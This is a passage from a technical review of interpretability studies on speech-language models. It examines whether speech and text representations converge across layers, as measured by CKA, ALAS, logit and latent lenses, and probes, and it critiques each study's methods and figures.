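*MOSS-Speech* gives the clearest word-level picture of the full shared-middle pattern. The OpenMOSS team drew a grid for each layer of a 28-layer model (numbered 0 to 27), with text tokens along one side and speech positions along the other. Word-by-word similarity appears as a bright diagonal. For one passage, the diagonal begins to appear at layer 7 and is clear by layer 11. At layers 25 and 26 it stands out less because similarity to other words also rises. At layer 27 all the similarities drop sharply.

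To put a number on this, the team first matched stretches of speech to stretches of text with an external aligner, which works from the sound, and then ran DTW within each stretch. For stretch $j$ at layer $i$, they divided the average cosine along the path, $\mathrm{DTW}_{i,j}$, by the average cosine between the same speech and the rest of the passage, $\mathrm{BG}_{i,j}$, plus a constant:

$$\mathrm{SS}_i = \sum_j \frac{\mathrm{DTW}_{i,j}}{\mathrm{BG}_{i,j}+\lambda}.$$

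The constant $\lambda$ is the mean of all the DTW values across layers. It keeps the ratio from becoming very large when the background is near zero, but it also weakens the correction. If $\lambda$ = 0.5 and matched and unmatched text both have a similarity of 0.3 to the speech at some layer, each stretch contributes 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.38. If both similarities rise to 0.8, each stretch contributes 0.8 / 1.3 = 0.62, although the matched words still have no advantage. Part of the score's rise through the early layers and of its fall at layer 27 could therefore come from changes that affect every pair of states. The diagonal in the grids is better evidence than the score because a change common to all cells would not produce a diagonal.

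### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment compares the relations among words instead of comparing each speech state with its text state directly. Suppose the matching step has produced $N$ pairs for one question. The $N$ speech states form the rows of a matrix $X$, and the $N$ text states the rows of $Y$. The table $K = XX^\top$ then holds the dot product of every two speech states, and $L = YY^\top$ does the same for text. With the centering matrix $H = I - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, which subtracts the means, the centred tables are $K' = HKH$ and $L' = HLH$, and linear CKA is

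$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle K', L'\rangle_F}{\|K'\|_F\,\|L'\|_F}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two tables, so CKA is the cosine between the tables. It is high when words with similar speech states also have similar text states. If each state were a single number, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two lists.

Centering fixes the main problem with raw cosines by removing any component that all the states of a layer share. But CKA has other weaknesses. Like SVCCA, it ignores rotations, so a score of 1 does not mean that speech and text vectors point the same way. States with very long vectors dominate the tables, because dot products grow with length. CKA is also biased upward when there are few words and many dimensions. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so the tables for two unrelated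 sets of 60 such vectors both look like the identity matrix, and their CKA is close to 1. Real hidden states vary mostly along fewer directions, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

### A middle band in two models out of four

CKA can compare layers at different depths. Hsu and colleagues compared every speech layer with every text layer in four models, using 100 spoken questions each from the SpeechMMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) benchmarks. They matched speech to text with DTW at one layer, averaged the speech states that belonged to the same token, and kept that match for all the other layers. For each speech layer, they recorded which text layer had the highest CKA and what that value was.

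The layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o can be divided into three regimes. In the early regime, speech has low similarity to every text layer, including the earliest, so the adapter's output does not have the geometry of text. In the middle regime, the highest CKA is on average 1.5 to 2.3 times as high as in the early regime. The late regime begins where several consecutive speech layers in the last 40% of the network all match the same text layer best.

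The boundaries between regimes can shift with the benchmark. Both models have 28 layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the middle regime covers layers 10 to 21 on both benchmarks, but in MiniCPM-o it starts at layer 4 on SpeechMMLU and at layer 13 on BBH. MiniCPM-o would thus start to process speech like text a seventh of the way through its layers on SpeechMMLU and nearly halfway through on BBH.

The late regime is defined by which text layer matches best, so similarity does not have to fall there. The heatmaps support the claim that similarity rises between the early and middle layers, but the regime boundaries are not evidence that speech and text separate again before the output.

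Within the middle regime, each speech layer resembles a broad band of text layers about equally well. Much of this may simply be because each layer only adds an update to the previous one. Text layer 15 therefore resembles layers 14 and 16, and a speech layer that matches one will tend to match its neighbours. Hsu and colleagues at first attributed the broad band to the redundancy of speech, which spreads a word over several positions. Comparing text layers with each other in a heatmap would show how broad a band to expect without any speech.

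Hsu and colleagues compared the updates that Qwen2.5-Omni's layers make to speech states with those they make to the matching text states. For every speech layer, the most similar update came from the text layer with the same number. The average cosine similarity between updates from the same layer was 0.33 on SpeechMMLU and 0.30 on BBH, compared with 0.03 for different layers. This suggests that each layer processes speech and text in partly the same way. But a layer may add a similar vector to every state regardless of the word, which would produce the same agreement. Telling these explanations apart would require pairing each speech state with the text state for a wrong word.

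LLaMA-Omni's CKA is fairly high almost everywhere, between 0.40 and 0.66 on SpeechMMLU and between 0.51 and 0.82 on BBH, so it has no distinct band. Only the first two text layers are noticeably lower. On SpeechMMLU, every speech layer, including the adapter's raw output, matches text layer 15 best. The values could be this uniform because the speech and text representations are similar from the start, or because CKA is biased upward when there are few words.

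In Qwen2-Audio the middle band is missing, and similarity rises only in the last layers. On SpeechMMLU, 21 of the 33 speech layers match text layer 19 best. However, Xiang and colleagues found ordered matches in this model, which suggests that it does not keep speech and text apart until the end. The two results can both be right, because picking the correct speech position only requires that it have a slightly higher cosine than the others, while CKA depends on the whole pattern of dot products. Qwen2-Audio's raw speech states can be many times as long as its text states. If a few speech states are much longer than the rest, they could dominate that pattern and hide a correspondence between the other words.

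### The control without pooling

Averaging several speech states per token might create the middle band by smoothing away noise that is specific to speech. To test this, Hsu and colleagues repeated the analysis for Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o with one unaltered speech state per token, taken from the middle of the positions that DTW assigned to that token. As a baseline, they shuffled the text tokens 20 times, which paired each speech state with the wrong word from the same question.

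The table gives the rise in CKA from the early to the middle regime, after subtracting the rise under shuffling.

| Model | Benchmark | Rise beyond shuffled text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | SpeechMMLU | 0.095 | 0.087 to 0.103 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | BBH | 0.098 | 0.093 to 0.104 |
| MiniCPM-o | SpeechMMLU | 0.134 | 0.125 to 0.144 |
| MiniCPM-o | BBH | 0.092 | 0.084 to 0.099 |

The band was also five to eight text layers wider in the true order than in the shuffled order. Choosing the speech state at random from those assigned to the token gave similar results, so averaging did not produce the effect. Shuffling also controls for the bias from having few words, because that bias affects both orders.

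A more serious doubt is that the matching itself could favour the middle layers over the early ones. DTW looks for pairs that are similar at the layer where it runs. Hsu and colleagues ran it at layer 10 for SpeechMMLU and layer 20 for BBH, which are in the middle regime of both models, and applied the resulting pairs to the whole network. Shuffling does not correct for this, because the shuffled pairs lose the advantage that the search gave the real ones. Hsu and colleagues also tried running DTW at layers 0, 5, 10 and 20 in Qwen2.5-Omni, but they measured the shape of the best-match curve, which was less regular with layer 0, and not the size of the rise. Word times from a recogniser would avoid the problem. The OpenMOSS team set the boundaries of its stretches with an external aligner and still saw similarity rise with depth, so the choice of layer is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

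### ALAS and its late best layers

The Automatic Latent Alignment Score (ALAS) from Mousavi and colleagues uses Whisper's word times throughout. It measures how strongly each speech state favours the right token over the other tokens of the transcript. For speech position $i$ at layer $\ell$, let $S^\ell_{i,j}$ be its cosine with token $j$, and let $\mu^\ell_i$ and $\sigma^\ell_i$ be the mean and standard deviation of these cosines over all tokens. With $c_i$ for the correct token and $A$ for the set of positions that fall within a word,

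$$z^\ell_{i,j} = \frac{S^\ell_{i,j}-\mu^\ell_i}{\sigma^\ell_i}, \qquad \mathrm{ALAS}^\ell = \frac{1}{|A|\log T_t}\sum_{i\in A} -\log\frac{\exp(z^\ell_{i,c_i})}{\sum_{j=1}^{T_t}\exp(z^\ell_{i,j})}.$$

The fraction turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1, and the score is lower when the correct token has a higher probability. For position 3 in the DTW table, the cosines 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 become −1.07, 1.34 and −0.27 after standardising. The probability of "cat" is 0.77, and the score is 0.26 / log 3 = 0.23.

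If a state were equally similar to all $T_t$ tokens, each token would get a probability of $1/T_t$. The negative logarithm would then be $\log T_t$, and the score would be exactly 1. Mousavi and colleagues therefore take a score of 1 to mean no information, and a higher score to mean that the states are more similar to the wrong token.

In practice, an uninformative state scores above 1. Standardising scales even tiny random differences up to a standard deviation of 1, so the standardised similarities are never all equal. In the example, picking the correct token at random would give an average score of 1.45. For a 30-token transcript with normally distributed similarities, the average would be about 1.15. A score of 1.0 can therefore reflect some real signal, and SALMONN's scores of 1.10 to 1.14 look like chance rather than a preference for wrong words.

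Mousavi and colleagues tested four models on three tasks: recognising emotions (IEMOCAP), answering questions about spoken passages (LibriSQA) and answering multiple-choice questions about speech (MMAU). The new model among them is Audio Flamingo 3, built on the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B. The table converts each best layer to a fraction of the model's depth. The last column gives the change in score when they replaced the transcript's text states with those of another recording, chosen at random. A positive number means that the right transcript fits better.

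| Task | Model | Best layer | Fraction of depth | ALAS | Change with wrong transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | Audio Flamingo 3 | 28 of 28 | 1.00 | 1.04 | +0.08 |
| IEMOCAP | Qwen2-Audio | 16 of 32 | 0.50 | 1.05 | +0.10 |
| IEMOCAP | Qwen2.5-Omni | 27 of 28 | 0.96 | 0.99 | +0.08 |
| IEMOCAP | SALMONN | 18 of 40 | 0.45 | 1.10 | −0.02 |
| LibriSQA | Audio Flamingo 3 | 20 of 28 | 0.71 | 0.97 | +0.23 |
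| LibriSQA | Qwen2-Audio | 32 of 32 | 1.00 | 1.02 | +0.20 |
| LibriSQA | Qwen2.5-Omni | 22 of 28 | 0.79 | 1.04 | +0.18 |
| LibriSQA | SALMONN | 38 of 40 | 0.95 | 1.14 | −0.03 |
| MMAU | Audio Flamingo 3 | 27 of 28 | 0.96 | 0.92 | +0.10 |
| MMAU | Qwen2-Audio | 32 of 32 | 1.00 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| MMAU | Qwen2.5-Omni | 22 of 28 | 0.79 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| MMAU | SALMONN | 35 of 40 | 0.88 | 1.10 | +0.01 |

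Ten of the 12 best layers lie in the last 30% of the network. One of the two exceptions belongs to SALMONN, where the score does not indicate the right transcript anyway. Mousavi and colleagues warn that the curves are broad plateaus and suggest treating each best layer as the centre of one. A best layer that is also the last layer cannot be the centre of a plateau, since the score is presumably still improving when the network ends. They also relate the depths to how each model's encoder was built, but raw layer numbers are misleading for this comparison because SALMONN's layer 38 is shallower relative to its network's depth than Qwen2-Audio's layer 32.

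These late layers differ only slightly from the CKA band in Qwen2.5-Omni, where the middle regime ends at layer 21 and ALAS is best at layer 22 on the two tasks that depend on wording. In Qwen2-Audio, both measures find the strongest similarity at the very end. The two measures may also differ because CKA can match a speech layer with a text layer at any depth, while ALAS compares speech and text at the same layer. CKA can be high when words have the same relations to one another in speech and text, even if the speech states point in other directions, whereas ALAS requires each speech state to point towards its own token. A model could establish the relations in the middle layers and align the directions only later.

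The late best layers are evidence against the idea that models generally bring speech and text together in the middle layers and then separate them. Of the word-level studies, only *MOSS-Speech* clearly shows the separation, in a model that has to predict speech units as well as text. In Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, speech and text mostly stay aligned, or become more aligned, near the output.

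The match is modest everywhere. The best score is 0.90, far from the 0.03 that a state would get if the correct token stood out alone among 30. The match looks somewhat better by the mean reciprocal rank of the correct token. Audio Flamingo 3 reaches 0.38 on LibriSQA by this measure, whereas a random ranking of 30 tokens would give 0.13.

A better ALAS does not reliably go with better answers either. On MMAU, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio both have an ALAS of 0.90, but they answer 76% and 54% of the spoken questions correctly. Over all 12 combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between ALAS and accuracy is −0.43, which is in the expected direction but not statistically significant. Mousavi and colleagues also compared ALAS between recordings where a model gave similar answers to speech and text and recordings where its answers differed. On LibriSQA, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2-Audio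 had better ALAS when the answers agreed, but on MMAU, ALAS was better when the answers differed.

### Shuffled words and wrong transcripts

The shuffled positions in the CKA study and the wrong transcripts in the ALAS study rule out different explanations. Shuffling keeps the question and its words, so the topic, the length and any component common to all states stay the same. If the true order still gives a higher similarity, the match between positions must matter. But shuffling destroys both the pairing of each word with itself and the rough alignment of early speech with early text. A model could pass this test without representing any word similarly in speech and text, if its speech and text states only drifted in the same way from the start of an input to its end.

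A wrong transcript keeps that drift, since its first words still come first, but removes the matching words. It also changes the topic, but a general resemblance between passages on the same topic should have little effect on ALAS. The score standardises each speech state's similarities within one transcript, so a topic that made all the tokens equally more similar would cancel out. For Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, the change of 0.18 to 0.23 on LibriSQA is therefore good evidence of a match between particular words. On IEMOCAP, the changes are about as large as their margins of error, which range from 0.07 to 0.11.

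SALMONN fails the test on all three tasks. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that its hidden states carry no transcript-specific signal, but that is too strong, because the model answers 67% of LibriSQA questions correctly from speech. Its speech positions can span two words, so a test that assigns each position to one token may miss information the model spreads across several.

The wrong-transcript test covers only the best layer of each model, with 80 pairs per task, so it does not show how similarity changes with depth. Hsu and colleagues do show this, but their only word-level baseline was shuffling. When they swapped in wrong questions, they compared one state per question, and the rise into the middle layers exceeded the baseline by at most 0.052. That figure is not directly comparable to the 0.09 to 0.13 from shuffling, which comes from comparing words within a question. It is still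 unknown whether the word-specific part of the similarity peaks in the middle layers or keeps growing, as ALAS suggests. Answering this would require running the wrong-transcript test at every layer, with word times from outside the model.

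## Reading words out of speech states

ALAS ranks the right token against the other tokens of one transcript, usually a few dozen. In a harder test, researchers take a speech state alone and search thousands of words for the one it corresponds to. They use three decoders: the logit lens, the latent lens and linear probes. Each relies on a different property of the state, so a correct word is evidence of something different in each case.

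### Three decoders

The logit lens applies a model's final output step, which normally processes only the last layer's states, to the states of an earlier layer. Sternberg and colleagues write the resulting probability of token $x$ at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ as

$$p^{(\ell)}(x \mid i) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\mathrm{Norm}_f\!\left(h_i^{(\ell)}\right)\right)_x.$$

Here $\mathrm{Norm}_f$ is the model's final rescaling, $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ holds one vector per token, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "cat" has the highest probability at layer 15, a model that stopped at that layer would output "cat".

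The logit lens can work because each layer adds its update to a running sum, as explained in *AudioLens* (2025), which earlier applied the lens to attributes such as a speaker's gender. Once a layer has added a word in a form the output step can decode, the word stays readable unless later layers cancel it. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable for some text models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and noted that layers may represent the same feature differently. A layer can therefore contain a word that the lens fails to show. Words are easier to read from late layers because their states are closest to the form the output step decodes.

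The latent lens compares a state with text states instead of output vectors. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) developed it for images in *LatentLens*. They ran about three million captions through each language model, stored the states of every token at several layers, and looked up the nearest stored states for each image token. Across 15 models, an AI judge found 68% of image tokens interpretable with this method and 24% with the logit lens.

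Sternberg and colleagues use a simpler version for speech. They collect occurrences of each word in ordinary text, average its states at each layer, and rank the words by cosine similarity to a speech state from the same layer. When this ranking gives the correct word, the speech state is closer to the text states of that word than to those of most other words, which shows convergence at the level of words. A component shared by all text states doesn't favor the correct word. However, comparing only states from the same layer can miss matches between different layers. In the image models, for example, tokens in the early layers were most similar to text states from the middle layers.

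A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on the states while leaving the language model unchanged. Sternberg and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model and layer on five million speech positions with known words. Each probe chooses among the 10,000 most frequent text tokens and all the test words. Because the probe learns for itself how to map states to words, a correct prediction shows only that the speech state contains information about the word, not that the state resembles text.

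### A shift from speech units to text

Sternberg and colleagues applied all three decoders to SIMS-style models. In the interleaved training data, each word is either spoken or written, so no recording appears next to its own transcript. Training rewards the models for predicting the written word that follows a spoken stretch, but never for transcribing the word just spoken.

The logit lens gives a probability for every speech unit and text token at each layer, and these can be summed separately for speech and text. In the 28-layer SIMS model built on Llama 3.2, speech units dominate up to about layer 2 for speech input. Text tokens then dominate until about layer 26, after which speech units dominate again. For written input, the probability stays on text tokens throughout.

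This shift to text does not by itself show that the middle layers contain a transcript. The vocabulary has about 128,000 text tokens and only 500 speech units, so an uninformative state, with equal probability on every token, would put 99.6% of the probability on text. Sternberg and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only the top 200 tokens, but 200 tokens drawn at random from the joint vocabulary would include less than one speech unit on average, so this check does not rule out noise either. The shift back to speech units is easier to interpret, because noise would not favour such a small set and the model has to output a unit. Evidence for a transcript has to come from the particular words read out of the middle layers.

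### Current word, next word and answer

To look for particular words, Sternberg and colleagues wrote 282 short prompts with a single correct completion, such as "The capital of France is", and converted them to synthetic speech. They counted a word as recovered if its first token was among a decoder's top ten candidates at any of the word's speech positions, at any layer. If the tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, a hit shows only that the first one was recovered.

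The table gives the percentage of words recovered for three models and includes results for natural recordings. Each fraction is the share of training data that was interleaved.

| Model and speech | Logit lens: current / next | Latent lens: current / next | Probe: current / next |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMS Llama 3.2 3B (1/3), prompts | 62 / 24 | 68 / 41 | 88 / 31 |
| SIMS Llama 3.2 3B (1/3), natural | 72 / 27 | 40 / 20 | 89 / 57 |
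| Llama 3.2 3B (2/3), prompts | 49 / 16 | 72 / 34 | 82 / 32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2/3), natural | 58 / 17 | 52 / 28 | 88 / 59 |
| Qwen2.5 3B (1/3), prompts | 33 / 7 | 59 / 35 | 87 / 31 |
| Qwen2.5 3B (1/3), natural | 41 / 17 | 44 / 29 | 88 / 57 |

Some words appear in top-ten lists because they are common. As a control, Sternberg and colleagues scored 20 other words of similar frequency for each correct word, under the same rules. On the prompts, the latent lens recovered these control words 15% of the time in the SIMS model, compared with 68% for the spoken words. For the probe, the figures were 9% and 88%. The controls also scored well below the correct words with the logit lens.

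A frequency control does not rule out guessing from context. After "the capital of the United", a language model can predict "Kingdom" before the word begins, and the test would count this as recovering the current word. But if context explained most hits, the logit lens should find words about as often at their first position as at their last. In the SIMS model, it finds 9% of words at their first position and 34% at their last, so much of the signal depends on the sound of the word. Sternberg and colleagues also saw the model confuse words that sound alike, such as "line" for "lime".

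Several next words are often reasonable, so even perfect predictions would not give 100% recall. The factual answers are less ambiguous. At the last spoken word of a prompt, the logit lens ranks the unspoken answer in the top ten 42% of the time and first 23% of the time. In one example, "London" appears while the model processes a recording that ends before the answer.

The 42% figure probably overstates how often the model has settled on an answer. Many prompts ask for a day, a month, a colour or a number, and a list of ten candidates can cover all seven days of the week. The control words match the answer's frequency but not its category, so they don't correct for this. The 23% figure, which counts only answers ranked first, is more reliable.

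The probe's results for the next word also need careful interpretation. On natural speech, they are nearly the same for all three models, at 57% to 59%, while the logit lens results range from 17% to 27%. A probe can learn from its own training data that "United" often precedes "States", and then predict the next word from a state that contains only the current one. The probe's results for the current word also barely differ between models. This suggests that the probe mostly measures how well the states distinguish spoken words, which a model might do without representing them like text. Running the probe on a model trained only on speech would test this, but Sternberg and colleagues used only the logit lens in their wider comparison of training recipes.

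### Any layer, any position

A typical word covers six speech positions, and the model has 28 layers, so each word has about 168 chances to enter the top ten. If an unrelated word had a 0.1% chance each time, and the chances were independent, it would count as recovered in 15% of cases. The control words get the same number of chances, so the comparison with them is fair. But a recall of 62% does not mean that 62% of the transcript is readable at any one place in the model.

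With stricter counting, recall for the SIMS model and the logit lens falls from 62% to 39% when only the last quarter of each word's positions counts, and to 34% when only the last position counts. If each word is scored by the fraction of its positions that produce a hit, the average is 23%. All these figures still allow a hit at any layer. When a word appears at a given layer, it is usually at only one or two positions.

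Most recovered words also stay readable for fewer than five layers in a row. Of the words that the lens recovers at least once, 38% stay in the top ten for at least five consecutive layers and 17% for at least ten. Multiplying 38% by the overall recall gives about 23%, the share of all words that stay readable for at least five layers.

Measuring recall separately at each layer gives the best evidence on depth. With all three decoders, recall of the current word peaks in the later middle layers and falls towards the output. The probe's curve matters most because the probe is trained afresh at each layer, while the logit lens compares every layer with a fixed set of output vectors. Since the probe's recall also falls, the decline is not just a result of the output step switching to speech units.

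### Seven natural-speech corpora

Synthetic speech is unusually clear, and the prompts use simple words. Sternberg and colleagues therefore tested 300 utterances from each of seven collections of natural recordings, including audiobooks, parliamentary speeches, TED talks and spoken Wikipedia articles. All three decoders again found the current word more often than the next.

Five of the seven collections also supplied training data for the models. The other two, VCTK (short sentences read by many speakers) and Flickr8k (spoken image captions), gave the highest latent-lens results in all three models, so training on a collection cannot explain the effect. In the SIMS model, these results were 76% for VCTK and 68% for Flickr8k. The lowest were 25% for spoken Wikipedia and 26% for parliamentary speeches, still well above the matching controls of about 6%.

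Whether natural speech is harder depends on the lens. When the test moves to natural speech, the SIMS model's recall rises from 62% to 72% with the logit lens but falls from 68% to 40% with the latent lens. The latent lens represents each word by one average over its contexts, which may work poorly for the longer and more varied sentences of natural speech. The percentages depend too much on the lens and the test set to be a good estimate of how much of the speech the model "transcribes".

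### Models that output only text

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) applied the logit lens to Qwen2-Audio and to Ultravox, an audio model built on Llama 3.1. Billa took the most probable token at each position and measured the fraction of these tokens that appeared anywhere in the transcript. This measures precision, so it can't be compared directly with recall. Every word in the transcript could appear at one position, and the score could still be low because the other positions give tokens that aren't in the transcript.

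Billa also trained probes to spell out the speech. The main one uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which assigns a character or a blank to each position, then merges repeated characters and removes the blanks, so that "c c – a t t" becomes "cat". The score is 1 minus the character error rate. For comparison, Billa ran the same probe on Whisper's layers.

| Layer | Lens, Ultravox | Lens, Qwen2-Audio | Spelling, Ultravox | Spelling, Qwen2-Audio | Spelling, Whisper |
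|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| 24 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 31 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

With the lens, precision is near zero through layer 16 in both models. It reaches 0.34 in Ultravox at layer 31, the deepest layer tested, and peaks at 0.23 in Qwen2-Audio at layer 28. The probe detects information about the words much earlier, recovering half the characters from Qwen2-Audio at layer 0. The encoder has already done much of the recognition, and the later layers change the form of the information more than they add to it.

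Part of the late rise may reflect predictions of the next word. The last layers of a text model normally predict the next token, and since that word is also in the transcript, Billa's measure cannot distinguish a predicted word from the current one. One passage from Ultravox reads "the House of Commons in July" where the speaker gave a date in April. "In July" looks more like a plausible continuation than a misheard word. The measure also does not control for word frequency, so a decoded "the" counts as correct whenever the transcript contains one.

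Billa links Ultravox's higher precision to its closer agreement with a cascade. The comparison is uneven, though, because Billa applied the lens only to the audio positions in Ultravox but to all positions in Qwen2-Audio. Predictions at the written-prompt positions need not match the transcript, so including them could have lowered Qwen2-Audio's precision.

The spelling scores are also hard to compare. The probe scores at most 0.26 on the Whisper layers in the table, although Whisper certainly encodes the words. This kind of probe outputs at most one character per position, and ordinary speech runs to about 15 characters a second. Any model that shortens its input to fewer than 15 positions a second will therefore score low, whatever its states contain. This makes the low score for Ultravox's early layers weak evidence for Billa's conclusion that its connector passes on almost no text structure.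 The high score for Qwen2-Audio is more informative, because a probe can't spell words that the states do not distinguish.

### Answers in the middle layers of Qwen3-Omni

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, used the logit lens to look for answers instead of transcripts. They tested Qwen3-Omni, whose main network has 48 layers, on 140 audio clips (83 mainly sounds, 57 speech) with multiple-choice questions. The audio comes before the written question in the input, so the states at the audio positions cannot depend on the answer options.

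For each option, Fan and colleagues recorded the best rank its first token reached at any audio position in layers 17 to 38. An earlier study of text models described this middle band of layers as a workspace where concepts the model can put into words become readable. Fan and colleagues then kept the question and options the same and replaced the clip with a mismatched one or silence. The median rank of the correct answer, out of 152,064 tokens, was 2,297 with the real clip, 5,040 with a mismatched clip and 26,241 with silence.

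The audio clearly affects these ranks. Still, a median of 2,297 means the correct answer never ranked near the top for half the clips. Fan and colleagues' most vivid examples are hand-picked. In one, about a president who had to resign, the lens shows "water" and "gate" at neighbouring positions, then "scandal", "president" and "Nixon", although the model's own transcription of the clip is garbled. Fan and colleagues caution that a failed transcription does not prove the words were never spoken.

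To locate the signal, they picked the best-ranked option in each band and counted how often it was correct. The table gives this accuracy in percent, averaged so that guessing would score 25.

| Layers | Real clip | Mismatched clip | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, before 17 | 41.0 | 31.8 | 38.0 |
| Middle, 17 to 38 | 40.0 | 32.2 | 21.8 |
| Late, after 38 | 48.9 | 26.3 | 34.7 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the audio signal separates most cleanly in the middle band, because the gap between real audio and silence is largest there. The gap is wider than in the early band because silence scores lower, while real audio scores about the same. Silence also fills fewer positions, so each option has fewer chances to rank well. Mismatched clips are a closer control because they fill nearly as many positions as real clips do. Real audio outscores them by 9.2 points in the early band, 7.8 in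 the middle and 22.6 in the late one. This is better evidence for a signal that strengthens towards the output than for one that peaks in the middle.

The high score for silence in the early band is also odd. Fan and colleagues attribute it to the printed options, but the audio positions come before those options, so the options can't affect them. More likely, the output step ranks some option words above others whatever the input.

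Although the clips and questions are in English, only 53% of the top tokens that are real words are English, and 39% are Chinese. The Chinese word for music ranks first in 30% of music clips and 6% of other clips, so it tracks the content of the audio. A recall test that accepts only the English word would miss such cases. These cases also suggest that the lens recovers something closer to a concept than a transcript, at least in clips where much of the content is not speech.

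### Upcoming words during listening

A full-duplex model processes the user's speech while producing its own. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang et al., 2026) applied the logit lens to one such model, PersonaPlex. At each step, PersonaPlex predicts text and audio for its own side of the conversation. While the user talks, that output is mostly padding and silence.

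The middle layers nevertheless contain the user's words, including some the user has not yet said. In a question about the "pros and cons" of renewable energy, the lens shows "pro" at the position of "their", "and" at "pros", and "con" and "cons" at "and". In another question, "water" appears at "tap". As in SIMS, the text in the middle layers differs from what the model is about to output, so it can't simply be an early version of the output.

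Chang and colleagues present these words as examples and give no recall rate. "Pros and cons" is a fixed phrase, and anyone who scans many layers for matches will find some by chance. They also measure the probability that the states assign to the user's next audio token. Averaged over 100 queries, it stays high while the user speaks and falls quickly afterwards. This shows that the model predicts the incoming sound, but it doesn't show how often the model predicts the words.

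### From a decoded word to a used one

Decoding gives more specific evidence than similarity alone. A shared topic or position can make speech and text states more similar, but neither would rank the exact word first among thousands of candidates, as the logit lens does for 37% of the words in the SIMS prompts. With the latent lens, many of these speech states are also found to be close to text states of the same word. Decoding can also reveal content that the transcript lacks, such as an answer or an upcoming word.

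The decoded text may still differ from the information the model relies on. Billa decoded Ultravox's states at layer 31 and gave the text to a separate copy of Llama 3.1. On a news-topic task, the copy answered 88% of questions correctly, compared with 87% for Ultravox, and the two almost always gave the same answer. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the copy scored 51%, about chance, while Ultravox scored 84%. Ultravox must therefore use information that the decoded text lacks, perhaps from other layers or from lower-ranked words. Billa argues that close agreement would mean that the decoded text causes Ultravox's predictions, but the news result shows only that the text is sufficient for another model, and a few keywords are enough to identify a topic.

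Conversely, a correct answer can be readable in the middle layers but not reach the output. Fan and colleagues examined 87 trivia questions that Qwen3-Omni answered correctly when they were written and incorrectly when they were spoken. The correct answer was readable in the middle layers for 83% of the written versions and 62% of the spoken ones. In some of the spoken cases, it ranked first.

Sternberg and colleagues found that, across SIMS-style models, recall of the current word correlates with factual knowledge from speech (rank correlation 0.70). But the models differ in size and training, and better training could improve both without one causing the other.

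In *From Semantics to Readout*, Ma, Sang and colleagues (2026) give an example of information being present before the model could use it well. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni to state when a sound occurs in a recording, leaving the encoder fixed. The audio states most similar to the sound's name occurred at much the same times before training as after, yet training raised the average overlap between predicted and true intervals from 37% to 68%. They also inserted individual audio states into a written prompt and had the model name the sound. The trained model did better, and a comparison that mixed the two versions traced most of the gain to the layers that read the states. The study tested sound events, not spoken words, but a model could similarly fail to make good use of a transcript that researchers can decode from its speech states.

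## How training and output type shape the convergence

SIMS models form readable text in their middle layers without being trained to transcribe. This text then fades in the layers closer to the output, which rarely happens in models that output only text. Comparing training runs helps explain why the text appears, and comparing models with different output types helps explain why it fades.

### How interleaving could align speech and text

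In an example from Sternberg and colleagues, an interleaved sequence begins with the written words "the monkey climbed", continues with speech units 14, 62, 9 and so on, and ends with the written word "tree". A marker token before each stretch shows whether speech or text follows. Such sequences are made from recordings. A speech recogniser finds when each word starts and ends, and a program then keeps some stretches as speech and replaces the rest with their transcript. In SIMS, the spoken stretches average ten words and cover about 30% of the words.

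The training objective is ordinary next-token prediction,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where each $x_t$ can be a text token or a speech unit. To give "tree" a high probability, the model has to extract from the speech units whatever makes "tree" likely. A pretrained text model can already do this when the whole sentence is written. If the early layers make the speech states similar to the text states of the same words, the later layers can predict "tree" with little change. Otherwise, the model has to learn a second route from speech to "tree", and one for every other association it knows from text. Training probably finds the shared route first because it requires less new learning, but two separate routes could reach the same loss.

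Nguyen and colleagues trained Spirit LM on interleaved speech and text, hypothesizing that this would produce such an alignment. The direct signal is sparse, since speech switches to text only about three times per 100 words of SIMS data. But all the written words after a switch can depend on the spoken words before it. Maimon and colleagues also change the interleaving pattern on each pass through the data, so a word can be text in one pass and speech in the next. If this account is right, interleaving should help little when a model has no text predictions to reuse.

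### Eight versions of one model

Sternberg and colleagues trained seven versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and compared them with the official SIMS model. They varied the starting weights and the mix of speech-only, text-only and interleaved sequences. The table gives the percentage of spoken words that the logit lens ranks first, in the top 10 or in the top 30, at any layer and any position within the word.

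| Starting weights | Training data | First | Top 10 | Top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1/3 interleaved (official SIMS) | 37.2 | 61.9 | 73.8 |
| Pretrained | 1/3 interleaved | 32.7 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
| Pretrained | 2/3 interleaved | 27.3 | 49.1 | 65.0 |
| Pretrained | 5/6 interleaved | 0.0 | 2.7 | 17.0 |
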